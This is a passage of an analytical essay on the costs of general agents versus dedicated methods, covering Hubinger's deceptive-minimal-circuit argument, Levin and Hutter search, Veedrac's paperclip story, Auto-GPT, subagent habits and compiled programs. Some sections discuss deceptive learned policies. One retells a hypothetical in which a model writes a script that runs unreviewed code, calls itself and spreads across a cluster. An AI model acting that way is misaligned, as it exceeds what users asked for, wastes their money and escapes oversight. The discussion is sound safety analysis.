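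The question also needs a restriction that nobody has stated precisely. A circuit that predicts a chess player's moves may need to plan, because planning is part of what it predicts. Christiano wanted to ask about "generic" problems, but admitted he had no clear definition of that word or of "daemon".

### A circuit that learns

In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Evan Hubinger argued that even the smallest circuit can misbehave. He starts from a set of varied tasks, such as "classify this image according to this training data". He assumes that the smallest circuit able to handle the whole set uses the data to search for a good policy (a rule for choosing what to do) and then runs it, rather than storing an answer for each task.

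He then assumes that for at least one task in the set, the search finds a deceptive policy, which does well in training but fails badly elsewhere because it pursues a different aim. Finally, he combines all the tasks into one, which starts in a situation drawn at random from one of the original tasks and has no actions that lead from one original task to another. Doing well on the combined task means doing well on average across the set, so the same circuit is the smallest for both. There is therefore a single task whose smallest circuit learns and sometimes runs a deceptive policy.

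Christiano's method of cutting out superfluous reasoning fails here because that reasoning is in the policy the circuit finds, not in the circuit itself, and a quick search does not find the leanest policy. If a search finds a policy that wastes 500 gates' worth of work, and finding a version without the waste would take 100,000 more gates, the smallest circuit leaves the waste in. *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), also by Hubinger, adds that the fastest search will favour whatever algorithms are easiest to reach, and that these are probably simple and easy to specify. That brings back the simplicity prior, which caused the trouble in Solomonoff induction.

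A commenter pointed out that the proof would work with any other property in place of deception. The proof also doesn't use the assumption that the circuit searches. It needs only a set of tasks whose smallest circuit is deceptive on one of them, and it combines that set into a single task. Hubinger agreed that the proof could be more general, and said that the account of learning was there to make the assumption plausible. Any weakness in the argument therefore lies outside the formal part, in whether the smallest circuit for a set of tasks is ever one that learns.

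The obvious alternative to a learner is a lookup table, which stores the right answer for every problem. Hubinger concedes that the table will probably be smaller at first. But it grows with each problem added, while a learner does the same amount of work per problem regardless of how many there are. Suppose each stored answer takes 1,000 gates and a learner takes 5 million gates in all. For 100 problems, the table needs 100,000 gates and is 50 times smaller than the learner. The two are equal at 5,000 problems, and at a million problems the table needs a billion gates, 200 times as many as the learner. This break-even point, counted in gates instead of dollars, depends only on the number of distinct problems, because repeating a problem adds no gates to either circuit.

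The result changes if we measure running time on an ordinary computer. A program can find one entry among a million sorted ones in about 20 comparisons without reading the rest, whereas a circuit contains every entry, used or not. A program that uses a huge table can therefore be very fast even though the equivalent circuit is very large. Whether the learner ever overtakes the table depends on whether the measure includes storage.

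Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, raised a stronger objection in the comments. People use machine learning to recognise images because they can't write a program that does it directly. The direct program would still be faster, he argued, "if we had some way of finding it". The reasoning for removing a daemon from the smallest circuit should also apply to a search, which could be replaced by its result. A program that handles several kinds of task could first identify the kind and then run the best routine for it.

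Shah's design can be much smaller than a full table. Suppose a million problems fall into 50 families. If each family needs a routine of 20,000 gates, and 10,000 more gates identify the family, the whole circuit takes 1.01 million gates, about a fifth of the learner's 5 million. The learner is smaller only if there are at least 250 families. With good heuristics, the crossover depends on the number of families, which may be far lower than the number of problems.

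Hubinger answered with the task of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function, where the possible functions don't fall into obvious families. He said he would be surprised if anything were faster than a method like gradient descent, which repeatedly steps downhill. Shah accepted that a table can't cover infinitely many functions, but still expected the fastest solution to be a collection of very good heuristics. He saw learning as what someone does when they don't yet know enough to write the heuristics down.

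The convex example supports only part of Hubinger's argument, by making it plausible that searching sometimes takes a smaller circuit than storing answers. But finding the minimum of a convex function takes a few lines of arithmetic, and nothing in those lines could form an aim or behave differently once a test is over. The smallest circuit would contain a deceptive reasoner only if it searched through a set of programs that includes reasoners, and neither man gave a task for which that method provably needs the smallest circuit. The 2022 post on speed and simplicity priors also expresses reservations about Hubinger's proof.

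*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, explains that a model which must give good outputs for a wide variety of inputs can gain by planning instead of memorising an output for each situation. It adds that this can happen in any flexible model trained by gradient descent, including one that predicts the next word, and that nothing guarantees the planner's objective will match the one used in training. According to *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, it is uncertain how far results about circuits apply to such models. Training usually adjusts a network of fixed size, so it doesn't reward using fewer gates.

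Even if Hubinger is right, a goal-directed part inside a program differs from an agent that somebody decides to build. The planner inside a circuit is there because a search for a small circuit happened to favour it, and it can act on the world only through the circuit's output. The planners in Armstrong's examples deliberately choose to make an agent. Hubinger's argument applies to them only indirectly, by suggesting that a general method can be more compact than a long list of special ones.

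The model also leaves out the largest part of the work, which is finding the smallest circuit. That circuit takes the least computation to run, but its gate count doesn't include the search for it. In a circuit with only 20 inputs and 100 gates, each gate can be one of 16 kinds, and each of its two inputs can come from up to 120 places. That gives up to 230,400 options per gate and up to about 10^536 designs. Shah's direct program may well exist, but someone who has to find it by trial and error would never finish.

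### Trying every program

In 1973 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin described a search method whose running time does include the time spent finding a program. It applies to problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as factoring a large number, where multiplying the factors shows whether they are right. Levin search runs every possible program at once and checks each one's output. It is a general problem solver, but it has no goals or plans, so it isn't an agent in the usual sense. It still shows how much computation complete generality requires.

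The method gives short programs more time than long ones. A program that is l bits long gets a share of 2^−l of the total, so a 3-bit program gets an eighth and a 40-bit program gets about a trillionth. In practice the search goes in rounds. It sets a time limit T, runs each program for its share of T, and doubles T if none of them has succeeded. If some program of length l solves the problem in t steps, including the check, the whole search takes about

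2^l · t

steps, give or take a small factor for the repeated rounds. For a 40-bit program, 2^l is about 10^12. If that program finishes in one second, Levin search needs about 35,000 years to get the same answer. Forty bits is the length of five typed characters.

Theorists value the method because the factor 2^l stays the same however large the problem becomes. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) describes the method as a universal solver that is slower than a bespoke one by a constant factor, which depends only on the length of the bespoke solver's program. Someone who already knows the program avoids this slowdown, and each additional bit they don't know doubles it.

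Levin's formula is an upper limit, so a cleverer search might do much better. Silva (2026), in *The program is still there*, proves a matching lower limit for any search that learns about a candidate program only from its score, which measures how much of the desired output the program reproduces. The difficulty depends on what Silva calls the coupling width, the largest number of choices in a program that must change together before the score changes. These choices are like the digits of a combination lock, which gives no sign of progress until every digit is right. If each choice has eight options and ten choices are coupled, a search may have to try 7^10 combinations, or about 280 million, in the worst case.

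Silva proves that each bit of structure built into a search can at most halve the number of candidates left to try. The proof assumes, among other conditions, that the score records only complete success. A designer who supplies 15 of the 40 bits still leaves 2^25 candidates, or about 34 million. These are worst cases, and a score that rewards partial progress makes the search easier.

Silva also built OMNIS, a system that uses several specialised strategies to look for the program behind a sequence of numbers. One of its successes was Rule 30, a simple rule for switching a row of cells on and off that produces a chaotic column of 0s and 1s. OMNIS found a 74.5-bit program for it within a ten-minute limit on one Apple computer. A blind search through 2^74.5 candidates at a million a second would take about 850 million years.

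OMNIS gains that speed by giving up coverage. It found programs for 606 of 2,095 distinct sequences, and its fastest route to long programs can find only the kinds it is designed to construct. Silva proves that this loss is unavoidable if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If they do, every method that runs in a reasonable (polynomial) time misses almost all of some family of sequences, even though each sequence has a short, fast program. In mathematical terms, the objection to generality is that a method is either slow on some problems or unable to solve them. This counts against full generality, but most useful agents need far less than that.

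### A factor of five and an enormous constant

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, found a way to remove most of Levin's multiplication. The user supplies a program that solves the problem, however slowly, or an exact specification of what the answer should be. Hutter's algorithm then looks for something faster by dividing the computer's time between three processes:

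- A tenth of the time goes to listing every possible proof in a formal logic. Whenever one shows that some program always gives the right answer within a stated time, that program joins a list.
- Another tenth goes to working out the time limits of the listed programs for the input in question, to see which is fastest.
- The remaining 80% goes to running the fastest program known so far, for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, with a switch whenever a better program turns up.

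Let p be any program that provably solves the problem, t_p(x) its proven time limit on input x, and s_p(x) the time it takes to compute that limit. The algorithm's running time on x is then at most

5 · t_p(x) + d_p · s_p(x) + c_p.

On large enough problems the first term usually dominates, so a completely general algorithm is only about five times slower than the best provable program. But the exponential slowdown remains in the constants d_p and c_p, and c_p includes a factor of 2 raised to the length of the proof. A proof of 1,000 bits, about 125 typed characters, makes c_p larger than 10^300 steps.

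Hutter notes that the algorithm can remember how far it has got through the proofs, so c_p applies only to the first use. This makes c_p a fixed cost in the break-even formula. Suppose a known program takes an hour and an undiscovered one would take a minute. Ignoring the d_p term, Hutter's algorithm would eventually take about five minutes per use, saving 55 minutes each time. On a machine that performs 10^18 steps a second, it would break even only after more than 10^280 uses.

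Repeated use cannot make up for a fixed overhead of that size. The proof search would find nothing in any realistic period, so the algorithm would run the program its user already had, taking up to five times as long. Jürgen Schmidhuber, in whose group Hutter worked, quoted Levin's remark that "only math nerds would consider 2^500 finite" and called both methods academic exercises.

### Reusing earlier solutions

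Levin search and Hutter's algorithm reuse nothing from one problem when solving a different one. Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (2002) is a version of Levin search for a sequence of tasks. It permanently stores each working program it finds. On the next task, it spends half its time on programs that begin with the most recent successful program and half on programs written from scratch. The latter can still call any stored program, copy parts of it, or use it to change which instructions the search tries first.

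Splitting the search time in two limits the slowdown if earlier solutions turn out to be useless. The split at most doubles the search time, and repeatedly doubling the time limit at most doubles it again. If earlier solutions do help, they can speed up the search by a far larger factor.

Schmidhuber tested the solver on 60 tasks on an ordinary personal computer. In the first 30, it had to write n 1s followed by n 2s, for each n from 1 to 30. The other 30 were versions of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 30 disks, the shortest solution has more than a billion moves.

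The solver took about 0.3 days, or 30.7 billion steps, on the first six tasks. By then it had found a short program that calls itself and works for any length, and the next 24 tasks together took fewer than 20,000 further steps. Nearly all the steps went into finding the program, which had to be done only once. The solver then took about three more days to find a general solution to the Towers of Hanoi, another program that calls itself. This program first made the instructions in the earlier solution more likely to come up in the search. Schmidhuber estimates that this made the search about 1,000 times faster, and that it would otherwise have taken several years.

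A thousandfold speed-up is equivalent to knowing ten bits of the program in advance, since 2^10 is 1,024. Achille and Soatto prove a general version of this: for a universal solver that has learned from past data, the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the information that the data shares with the solution. The table applies this to the 40-bit program that runs in one second.

| Bits shared with past data | Bits left to find | Approximate search time |
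|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 35,000 years |
| 10 | 30 | 34 years |
| 20 | 20 | 12 days |
| 30 | 10 | 17 minutes |

This suggests why general agents are practical. A language model's training data contains many solutions and parts of solutions, so the model may need to find only a few more bits to solve a new task. Achille and Soatto treat a model that reasons in text as a solver of this kind. Their theory covers only tasks with a reliable check, such as code with tests or proofs with a proof checker. It gives the best possible speed-up, which a real model may not reach.

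Their results also show that the complexity of the process generating the tasks limits how much learning can speed up the search. If ten bits were enough to describe that process, learning could make the search at most about 1,000 times faster, however much data the solver saw. Learning can therefore help more when tasks come from a rich and varied source, provided they still have something in common. Most possible pairs of programs share nothing, as Schmidhuber notes, but the problems people care about tend to be closely related.

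Achille and Soatto show that a solver with unlimited time can find the best answer by brute force without learning anything, but one that has to be fast must have learned at least as many bits as the speed-up requires.

Reuse is much less attractive for a single bounded task. Schmidhuber's solver doesn't generate its own easier practice tasks, so somebody has to supply them in a helpful order, and he warns that a badly chosen sequence can take longer than solving the final task alone. Specialised knowledge could also have replaced the practice. The solver had 73 instructions, but its solution to the Towers of Hanoi needed only seven. Schmidhuber calculated that with those seven alone, it could have solved the ten-disk puzzle in under an hour without any easier tasks. But a person who knows which seven to keep can probably write the program, which is only a few lines long.

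The theorems also leave out the cost of the past data. Achille and Soatto assume the data is already available, which is reasonable for a user who calls an existing model. But if someone had to train a model just to find one 40-bit program, it would be cheaper to hire a programmer for an afternoon.

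## A language model asked for paperclips: assembling an agent from what is at hand

The planners in Armstrong's thought experiments all have goals of their own. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (Veedrac, 2022) tells a story about a system that has no goals but still writes an agent. The system is a language model with better intuition than any human. It remembers nothing between calls, and each call gives it the equivalent of about ten seconds of human thought. Its builder has read the arguments about AI safety and believes these limits make it harmless.

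The builder needs a lot of paperclips and asks the model for the best way to get them by tomorrow. The model suggests buying them online and names two shops. This is sensible but obvious, so the builder asks for a better way. The model replies with a shell script, a short list of commands for a computer to run.

The script first prompts the same model for a list of ideas. For each idea, it prompts the model again for code to carry it out, then runs that code immediately without showing it to anyone. Every prompt begins with a note that it is part of a script to get the most paperclips by tomorrow, along with instructions for calling the model. Any program the model writes can therefore call the model too.

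The builder reads the script and decides not to run it. Veedrac then imagines what might have happened if it had run. The code might have crashed or placed a pile of unwanted orders. In the worst case, one of the calls to the model detects that the programs are badly coordinated and returns a better version of the script. The programs launched by that version improve it again, and so on until they have spread across the local computer cluster and one well-organised branch has shut down the rest. The programs keep improving how they use the model, though the model itself gets no more intelligent.

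### Competence and an available tool

Veedrac's main claim is that the model can do all this without wanting to become an agent. Its training made it good at producing useful answers. To write the script, it needed only the information that models can turn simple ideas into working code, and a prediction that a program built on this would probably help. In the title's metaphor, the tiger is the power to find very good solutions, and an agent is one way that power does harm.

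This explains how a model without goals could come up with the script, but not why the script is a better answer than buying paperclips. It seems better partly because the wording changed. The builder asked for "lots" of paperclips, which a few boxes would satisfy, but the wording in the script's note is "the most", which no number can satisfy. The builder also asked for a better way without saying what was wrong with the first one. The script may well be better if "better" means more paperclips regardless of anything else, but the model's first answer was better if it means cheaper or less trouble.

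The script is also not quite an agent in the sense used here, because it never checks the results of the code it runs. Veedrac calls it an agent because it has a stated goal and a small routine for pursuing it. It could observe results and adjust only if one of the programs it started added that ability.

Forbidding the model to call itself doesn't solve the problem, because calling a different model is almost as easy. In Veedrac's story, the model responds to such a ban by outputting a suggestion that the user get another model and give it the same job. *All of Veedrac's Comments + Replies* makes the general point in a remark that appears to be about this story: blocking particular means doesn't make a capable system safe if it doesn't share its users' values.

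### What the script would cost

The fixed cost of this agent is the price of a few lines of text. At the illustrative price of $25 per million output tokens, a 150-token script costs less than half a cent. The model already exists, so objections based on the price of training don't apply.

The running cost is less predictable. Suppose the model lists 20 ideas, so the script makes 21 calls, each using 500 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. At $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, a call costs 2.75 cents and the whole script 58 cents. But the programs it starts can also call the model, and nothing in the script limits how many calls follow. If every program runs a similar script, each further level multiplies the cost by about 20.

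| Levels of scripts | Calls to the model | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | $0.58 |
| 2 | 441 | $12 |
| 3 | 8,841 | $243 |
| 4 | 176,841 | $4,863 |

Reliability is another problem. Veedrac points out that the model invented the name of the command for calling itself, because it could not know how its user runs it. The printed script also misspells the variable that holds each idea. A shell normally treats an unknown variable as empty, so the script would ask the model 20 times for code to implement nothing. The misspelling is probably Veedrac's own, but it shows how easily even a very short program can fail.

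The agent also puts the user's money at risk. It can save at most a few minutes of shopping, but the script tries every idea instead of choosing one, and Veedrac mentions a dozen Amazon orders as a possible result. If 1,000 paperclips cost $10 and the user needed only one of those orders, the other eleven waste $110. Even a one-in-ten chance of this adds $11 to the expected cost, more than the price of the paperclips. For an ordinary order, the model's first answer is clearly better.

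A large order with a short deadline could reverse this. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that no shop can deliver more than 50,000 paperclips by tomorrow and that only half the shops have that many. Asking a shop takes a person ten minutes, which costs $5 at $30 an hour. An agent does it for 60 cents, but assembling one that can safely deal with suppliers costs $300. The agent saves $4.40 per shop, so it breaks even after about 69 shops, which together could supply roughly 1.7 million paperclips.

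The deadline matters before that point, because one person can ask only 48 shops in an eight-hour day and find about 1.2 million paperclips. For an order between 1.2 million and 1.7 million, hiring a second person is still cheaper than assembling the agent. Above 1.7 million, the agent is cheaper.

The short deadline splits one purchase into dozens of separate enquiries, which gives the agent enough work to justify the resources needed to assemble it. A large order alone would not do this. With a month to spare, the buyer could place a single order with a manufacturer, which takes about as much effort for ten million paperclips as for ten thousand. Even with the short deadline, a fixed program could send the enquiries using fewer resources if all the shops answered in the same format. The agent's flexibility is worth the extra resources when they don't, for instance because some offer part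 of the quantity or a different delivery time.

### Objections from readers

The most critical commenter on Veedrac's essay felt that it presented a high-level intuition as if it were an argument. They objected especially to separating the ability to find good plans from agency, meaning the tendency to carry them out, because in practice an agent has to think while it executes a plan as well as beforehand. Veedrac replied that the story allows for this, since the model produces each action when it is needed, and that thinking of a good next action is still different from being the agent that takes it. The commenter conceded that they might have misread the essay, but thought the objection still applied.

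The objection affects the cost count because, if most of the thinking happens during execution, the few lines that start an agent are a poor guide to its total cost. Veedrac's distinction may be sound, but a user has to pay for both kinds of thinking.

Another reader asked why a model with no conception of itself would notice that it was part of a badly coordinated agent. Veedrac answered that the prompt could contain this information. In Veedrac's example, the prompt tells the model that it is one call among many, which goal the calls serve, how to start more calls and what those are likely to cost. The model can give a reply that fits this information without believing it. The script in the story lacks a cost estimate. An agent with one could at least compare the cost of another round of calls with that of a purchase.

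A commenter called dkirmani disputed the idea that training gives a model some "general optimality". No program can compress every book in the Library of Babel, an imaginary library that holds every possible text, so a method is good only relative to the books someone cares about. Veedrac replied that this is true but matters only in a world where observations are unrelated to one another. For practical purposes Veedrac seems to be right. Complete generality requires an impractical amount of computation, as Levin search does, but the tasks people set have a lot in common.

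A reader noted that many highly optimised results are harmless, such as a very precise measurement of a piece of wood. Veedrac agreed about the example but thought it was safe because the domain is so narrow. The only possible answer to a question about length is a number, whereas someone who asks how to get paperclips could be given any plan, including a script. A user can therefore rule out the script by asking for less, such as the name of a shop that delivers tomorrow.

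### Auto-GPT

In the story, the builder is careful enough not to run the code. One of Veedrac's readers doubted that everyone would be, and half-jokingly said someone might well build a tool to run such code at the press of a button. In March 2023, about a year after Veedrac published the story, the developer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, a free program that came close to this.

A user of Auto-GPT typed in a role and up to five goals. The program sent these to OpenAI's model GPT-4 with a list of available commands, such as searching the web, writing a file or running code. GPT-4 returned its reasoning, a short plan, some criticism of that plan and one command to run next. Auto-GPT ran the command, added the result to the history and called GPT-4 again. By default the user had to approve each command, but a "continuous" mode skipped this step. Unlike Veedrac's script, Auto-GPT chose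 each step after getting the result of the previous one, so it was an agent in the full sense.

One of its commands started further agents, and the standard prompt listed helpers running on the cheaper GPT-3.5 among its resources. The prompt also included a reminder that every command has a cost and an instruction to use as few steps as possible. Richards had thus told GPT-4 to economise, but this did not give it the judgement to do so well.

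Auto-GPT was free, but its users had to pay for calls to GPT-4, which then cost $0.03 per thousand input tokens and $0.06 per thousand output tokens. Because the model retained nothing between calls, Auto-GPT had to send the instructions and recent history again at every step. A step with 6,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens cost 21 cents. A run of 50 such steps cost $10.50, which was a lot for a task that a person could often do with a few searches.

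Most ambitious runs failed. GPT-4 could take in only about 8,000 tokens at a time, so it lost track of earlier work and often repeated it. Auto-GPT also tended to get stuck in loops, or to divide a goal into smaller goals without finishing any of them. Some goals, such as one enthusiast's suggestion of ending world hunger, made this worse because they gave the program no usable test for when to stop.

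Small error rates also compound over long runs. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and any mistake ruins it. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, only about 8% of runs succeed, and at $10.50 a run each success costs about $137. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, about 61% of runs succeed and each success costs about $17, roughly an eighth as much, even though the price of a call is the same.

Auto-GPT supports part of Veedrac's story. Making an agent from an existing model took little work, and many people ran one as soon as they could. Most of these runs ended in the first of Veedrac's three outcomes, in which the program breaks down, and none came close to the third. This is weak evidence against the third outcome, because the model in the story is far more capable than GPT-4 was. Auto-GPT's record is also weak evidence about present agents. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a guide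 for developers, describes the model as particularly effective at work that takes a person hours, days or weeks. Unreliability was the strongest practical argument against assembled agents in 2023, but that argument has become much weaker since.

### Subagents that nobody asked for

A reader of Veedrac's essay wondered whether companies would train their models not to write code that calls the model again. Developers have since done nearly the opposite, giving models a tool for starting subagents and training them to use it. During a task, the model can decide whether to do the next part itself or hand it to a subagent.

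A language model does not always choose the option that takes less work. In its guidance for developers, Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, may start subagents where a simpler, direct approach would do, such as when it explores code and a single text search would be faster and sufficient. This is a small version of Veedrac's story, in which a system makes an agent that nobody asked for, even though it has a direct solution available.

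Delegation can also improve results. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that letting Opus 4.6 start subagents raised its results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, by 2.8% over the best single-agent runs. One benefit is that a subagent starts with a fresh context window (the text a model can take into account at once), so a side task doesn't clutter the main one. If the improvement is 2.8 percentage points and subagents add $1 to the cost of each answer, they are worth using only when a correct answer is worth at least $36.

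The habit of delegating to subagents has changed from one model to the next. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* describes Opus 4.7 as more judicious about delegating than Opus 4.6, with fewer subagents by default. It recommends that developers explicitly ask for parallel subagents when they want them, for example for a job that involves many separate files. Its sample instruction tells the model not to start a subagent for work it can finish in a single response, such as tidying up a function it can already see. Later models still need such advice. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* lists delegation to subagents among the behaviours that most often need tuning, and its *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* includes subagents among the differences in behaviour that developers should know about.

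These documents, all from one company, show that the problem exists, but not how often it occurs or how much money it wastes. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, had a related problem while training its model Kimi K2.5 to direct teams of subagents. The model tended to do everything itself, so Moonshot gave it an extra reward for starting subagents. Because this encouraged the model to start them for no good reason, Moonshot added another reward for subtasks that the subagents completed. It phased out both rewards as training went on, so that only the quality of the final result counted.

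Moonshot's experience suggests why a model may learn a habit that isn't the cheapest way to do a task. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, and the reward may not account for cost. Suppose that on difficult training tasks a model succeeds 90% of the time when it works alone, at a cost of 50 cents per attempt, and 92% of the time with subagents, at a cost of $2. If only success earns reward, training favours subagents, even though each success then costs $2.17 instead of 56 cents. To make training favour working alone, the developer would have to reduce the reward for every dollar spent by more than the value of about 1.3 percentage points of success.

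The habit can then carry over to easier tasks, where delegation doesn't help. A model that has learned to use subagents to explore a large body of code may also use them when one search would find the answer. It can do this without comparing the cost of each approach, and it may have no information about either cost. But several subagents working at once can finish sooner than a single agent, which may justify the extra expense when someone is waiting.

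Opus 4.6 sometimes started an agent when a text search would have been a better answer. This fits Veedrac's claim that a model can create agents without wanting to, but it weakens the link between creating agents and optimality. In the story, the model writes an agent because that is a very good answer. The objection that agents take too many resources assumes a planner that weighs those resources against the benefit, and a model acting from habit may never make that comparison.

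The remedy is cheap, at least for needless subagents. A 50-token instruction adds 0.025 cents to each call at $5 per million input tokens. It covers its cost if it prevents one unnecessary 60-cent subagent in every 2,400 calls.

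## The Rubik's Cube and repeated office work: a general reasoner that writes a dedicated program

A model that starts a subagent for each part of a job repeats the general reasoning every time. It could instead reason once to write a program for the job, then run that program for each part, which costs almost nothing. The saving depends on how much reasoning it takes to find the program. The amount of reasoning required was already an issue in 2012, when Holden Karnofsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about AI that only gives advice.

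### Planning a route and solving a cube

In May 2012 Karnofsky published a critique of the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012) reprints his argument about tools and agents, which uses Google Maps as its main example. Google Maps scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. The essayist Gwern writes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that Karnofsky had raised the idea in a discussion with Jaan Tallinn a year before the critique.

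Karnofsky argued that programmers can separate choosing an action from carrying it out in nearly all modern software, so they could also build an advanced AI that calculates and explains but never acts. He thought such an AI would be extremely useful and far safer than an agent.

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, answered that even a route planner doesn't examine every route. It uses a quick estimate of the remaining distance to decide which routes to explore. Nobody has a perfect estimate for the Rubik's Cube, because looking at a scrambled cube doesn't show how many moves it needs. A human brain can't produce a 20-move solution by ordinary planning either. People managed it by studying the cube's mathematical structure and writing programs that search in a different way, which took about 30 years. Yudkowsky concluded that a planner that can beat the best known solutions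 must be able to do original research and write its own code, even if it only displays the answer.

A later reader, Eli, called this claim the crux of the argument and asked whether it was true.

### Twenty moves

The cube has about 43 quintillion positions. Methods that people can memorise typically take more than 40 moves, where a move is any turn of one face. A well-known program by Herbert Kociemba needs far fewer because it divides the search into two phases.

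The first phase brings the cube into one of about 19.5 billion positions that can be solved with any turns of the top and bottom faces and only half-turns of the other four. The second phase solves the cube using only those moves. For the first phase, the cube's positions fall into about 2.2 billion groups. The program therefore searches 2.2 billion groups and then 19.5 billion positions, instead of the product of the two numbers. Precomputed tables give the minimum number of moves still needed, so the program can abandon unpromising sequences early. If its first solution is too long, it tries a longer first phase that may allow a much shorter second one.

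Rokicki, Kociemba and colleagues proved in *God's Number is 20* (2010) that no position needs more than 20 moves. They divided the positions into the same 2.2 billion groups, then used symmetry to reduce the number they had to solve to about 56 million. Turning a scrambled cube upside down, for instance, doesn't change how many moves it takes to solve. The calculation would have taken a good desktop computer about 35 years, but Google donated time on enough idle computers to finish it in a few weeks.

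The proof was feasible partly because it didn't require finding the shortest solutions. Michael Reid had shown in 1995 that one position needs 20 moves, so it was enough to solve every other position in 20 moves or fewer. This was in effect satisficing with a threshold of 20. It let the program process whole groups of positions 500 times as fast. Finding the shortest solution to every position would have taken about 17,000 years of computing instead of 35. The difference is larger for single random positions. A desktop computer finds 3,900 solutions of 20 moves or fewer per second, but takes nearly three seconds to find one shortest solution.

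### Who pays for the search

If a desktop computer costs 20 cents an hour to run, a dollar pays for about 70 million solutions. An agent that reasons through each cube costs far more, at 60 cents an attempt.

The price per solution leaves out the research that produced the program. Suppose that research took ten person-years at $150,000 each, or $1.5 million. If no solver existed and an agent could reliably solve a cube for 60 cents, the agent would be cheaper for anyone with fewer than 2.5 million cubes to solve. Today anyone can download a solver, so a newcomer pays nothing for the research. But Yudkowsky's planner has to find solutions better than any people already have, and nobody has yet paid for that search, so a fair comparison adds the cost of the search to the cost of the direct route.

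The 35 years of computing are a separate expense, because they went into proving that 20-move solutions always exist, and the program can find those solutions without the proof. At 20 cents an hour, the proof would cost about $61,000, and it answers only one question. According to *God's Number is 26 in the Quarter-Turn Metric*, two researchers used another 29 years of computing time to find the maximum number of moves needed when a half-turn counts as two. Apparently most of the finished calculation can't be reused for a new question about the cube, though the understanding behind it can.

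The Rubik's Cube example supports Yudkowsky's claim that finding a very good dedicated method may take general intelligence. It doesn't show that the intelligence has to keep working afterwards or act in the world, since the finished program only has to handle cubes. Writing a solver is also no longer a test of original research, because a language model can draw on published ones.

### Splitting research into services

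In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questions whether the research itself needs a general agent. He describes AI as a collection of services, meaning tasks that a system performs for a client. Research and development also consists of tasks, such as designing a training algorithm, a benchmark or a chip, and none of them requires competence at everything. Some services would develop new services, so the collection could come to cover nearly every task without any single system needing every ability or a goal that outlasts its task.

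Drexler's case is partly economic. Buyers care about what a service does, how well it works and how much time, money and effort it takes to acquire. A translation program can run without the machinery that developed it, so a developer can spend heavily on building the program once and still make it cheap to run. If N copies of a system share the cost of training, each bears 1/N of it, and together they collect experience N times as fast as one copy. Drexler's example is a manufacturer that trains one driving system on the experience of every self-driving car in its fleet.

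But sharing costs also helps general systems. A model that millions of people use for thousands of kinds of task has a much larger N than a model for translating invoices. Drexler's argument supports central training over agents that each learn alone, but it doesn't show how broad the trained system should be.

He acknowledges the criticism that many separate systems could be expensive to develop, but expects automated development to help. In the earlier example of variety and repetition, with each kind of task repeated 1,000 times, a general agent was cheaper than dedicated tools once there were at least 67 kinds of task. If automation cut the cost of building each tool from $20,000 to $2,000, the tools would be cheaper no matter how many kinds there were.

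Drexler was less accurate about how developers would achieve broad abilities. He thought it implausible that training one undifferentiated system would be the best way to get both witty conversation and skilful driving, since transferring skills even between similar games was difficult. Developers have since trained single language models that converse, write programs and do research. His distinction between developing a system and using it has held up better. A released model is usually fixed software, and most people use it for bounded tasks.

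Yudkowsky's side would reply that the service that develops other services now has to do the hard part, because working out which subtasks a new problem contains takes general ability. Drexler concedes much of this. He treats "comprehensive" services as equivalent to general intelligence, accepts that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents, and says the services could build dangerous agents.

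Yudkowsky also gave an economic reason to expect systems that act on their own, which is that human advice usually isn't worth the trouble of getting it. Computers already reallocate memory and cars adjust the fuel mix without human approval. A system administrator who commented on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky's original critique, described the same pressure in his job. He would write a script to answer a question, and once its answers were reliable, he would let it act with as little human input as possible.

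But the administrator's scripts were fixed programs. A program that does only one job can act without permission, and a general reasoner can be limited to giving advice. Saving the cost of human approval is therefore a reason to let software act without permission, but not in itself a reason to make it general.

The history of the cube partly supports both Drexler and Yudkowsky. The proven maximum number of moves needed to solve any cube fell from 52 in 1981 to 20 in 2010 through the work of about a dozen people. Each published a result that others could build on, and in May 1992 Dik Winter improved on Reid's bound after one day. Nobody had to pursue the problem for all 29 years, so research of this kind doesn't require one agent with a lasting goal. But every contributor was a human with general intelligence, so the history doesn't show that narrow services would have been enough.

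Drexler's view requires that someone can divide a problem into parts, specify them and check the results using fewer resources than it would take to keep one system working on the whole. Cube research suited this approach unusually well because each advance was a number with a proof. To show that the research needs a general agent with lasting goals, Yudkowsky's side would have to show that too much is lost when the work is divided and handed over. Such a loss is more plausible when nobody can tell whether an intermediate result is right, or even useful, until the whole project is finished.

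### Writing the program once

Companies now face a smaller version of this choice. They can have a general model do a recurring office task every time, or have the model write a program for it once. Programmers call the second option compiling the task, by analogy with translating a program into a form a computer can run directly.

*Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared using a model for every request with having it write a program once, on 400 tasks that involve choosing the right software function for a request and filling in its inputs. Several of the paper's authors work at XY.AI Labs, a company with an interest in the result. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 used 552 tokens to handle each request directly and 9,600 tokens to write a program that then ran without it, so the two approaches break even at about 17 requests. At 1,000 requests, the direct approach had used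 57 times as many tokens as the program. It also took two seconds per request, compared with 4.5 thousandths of a second for the program.

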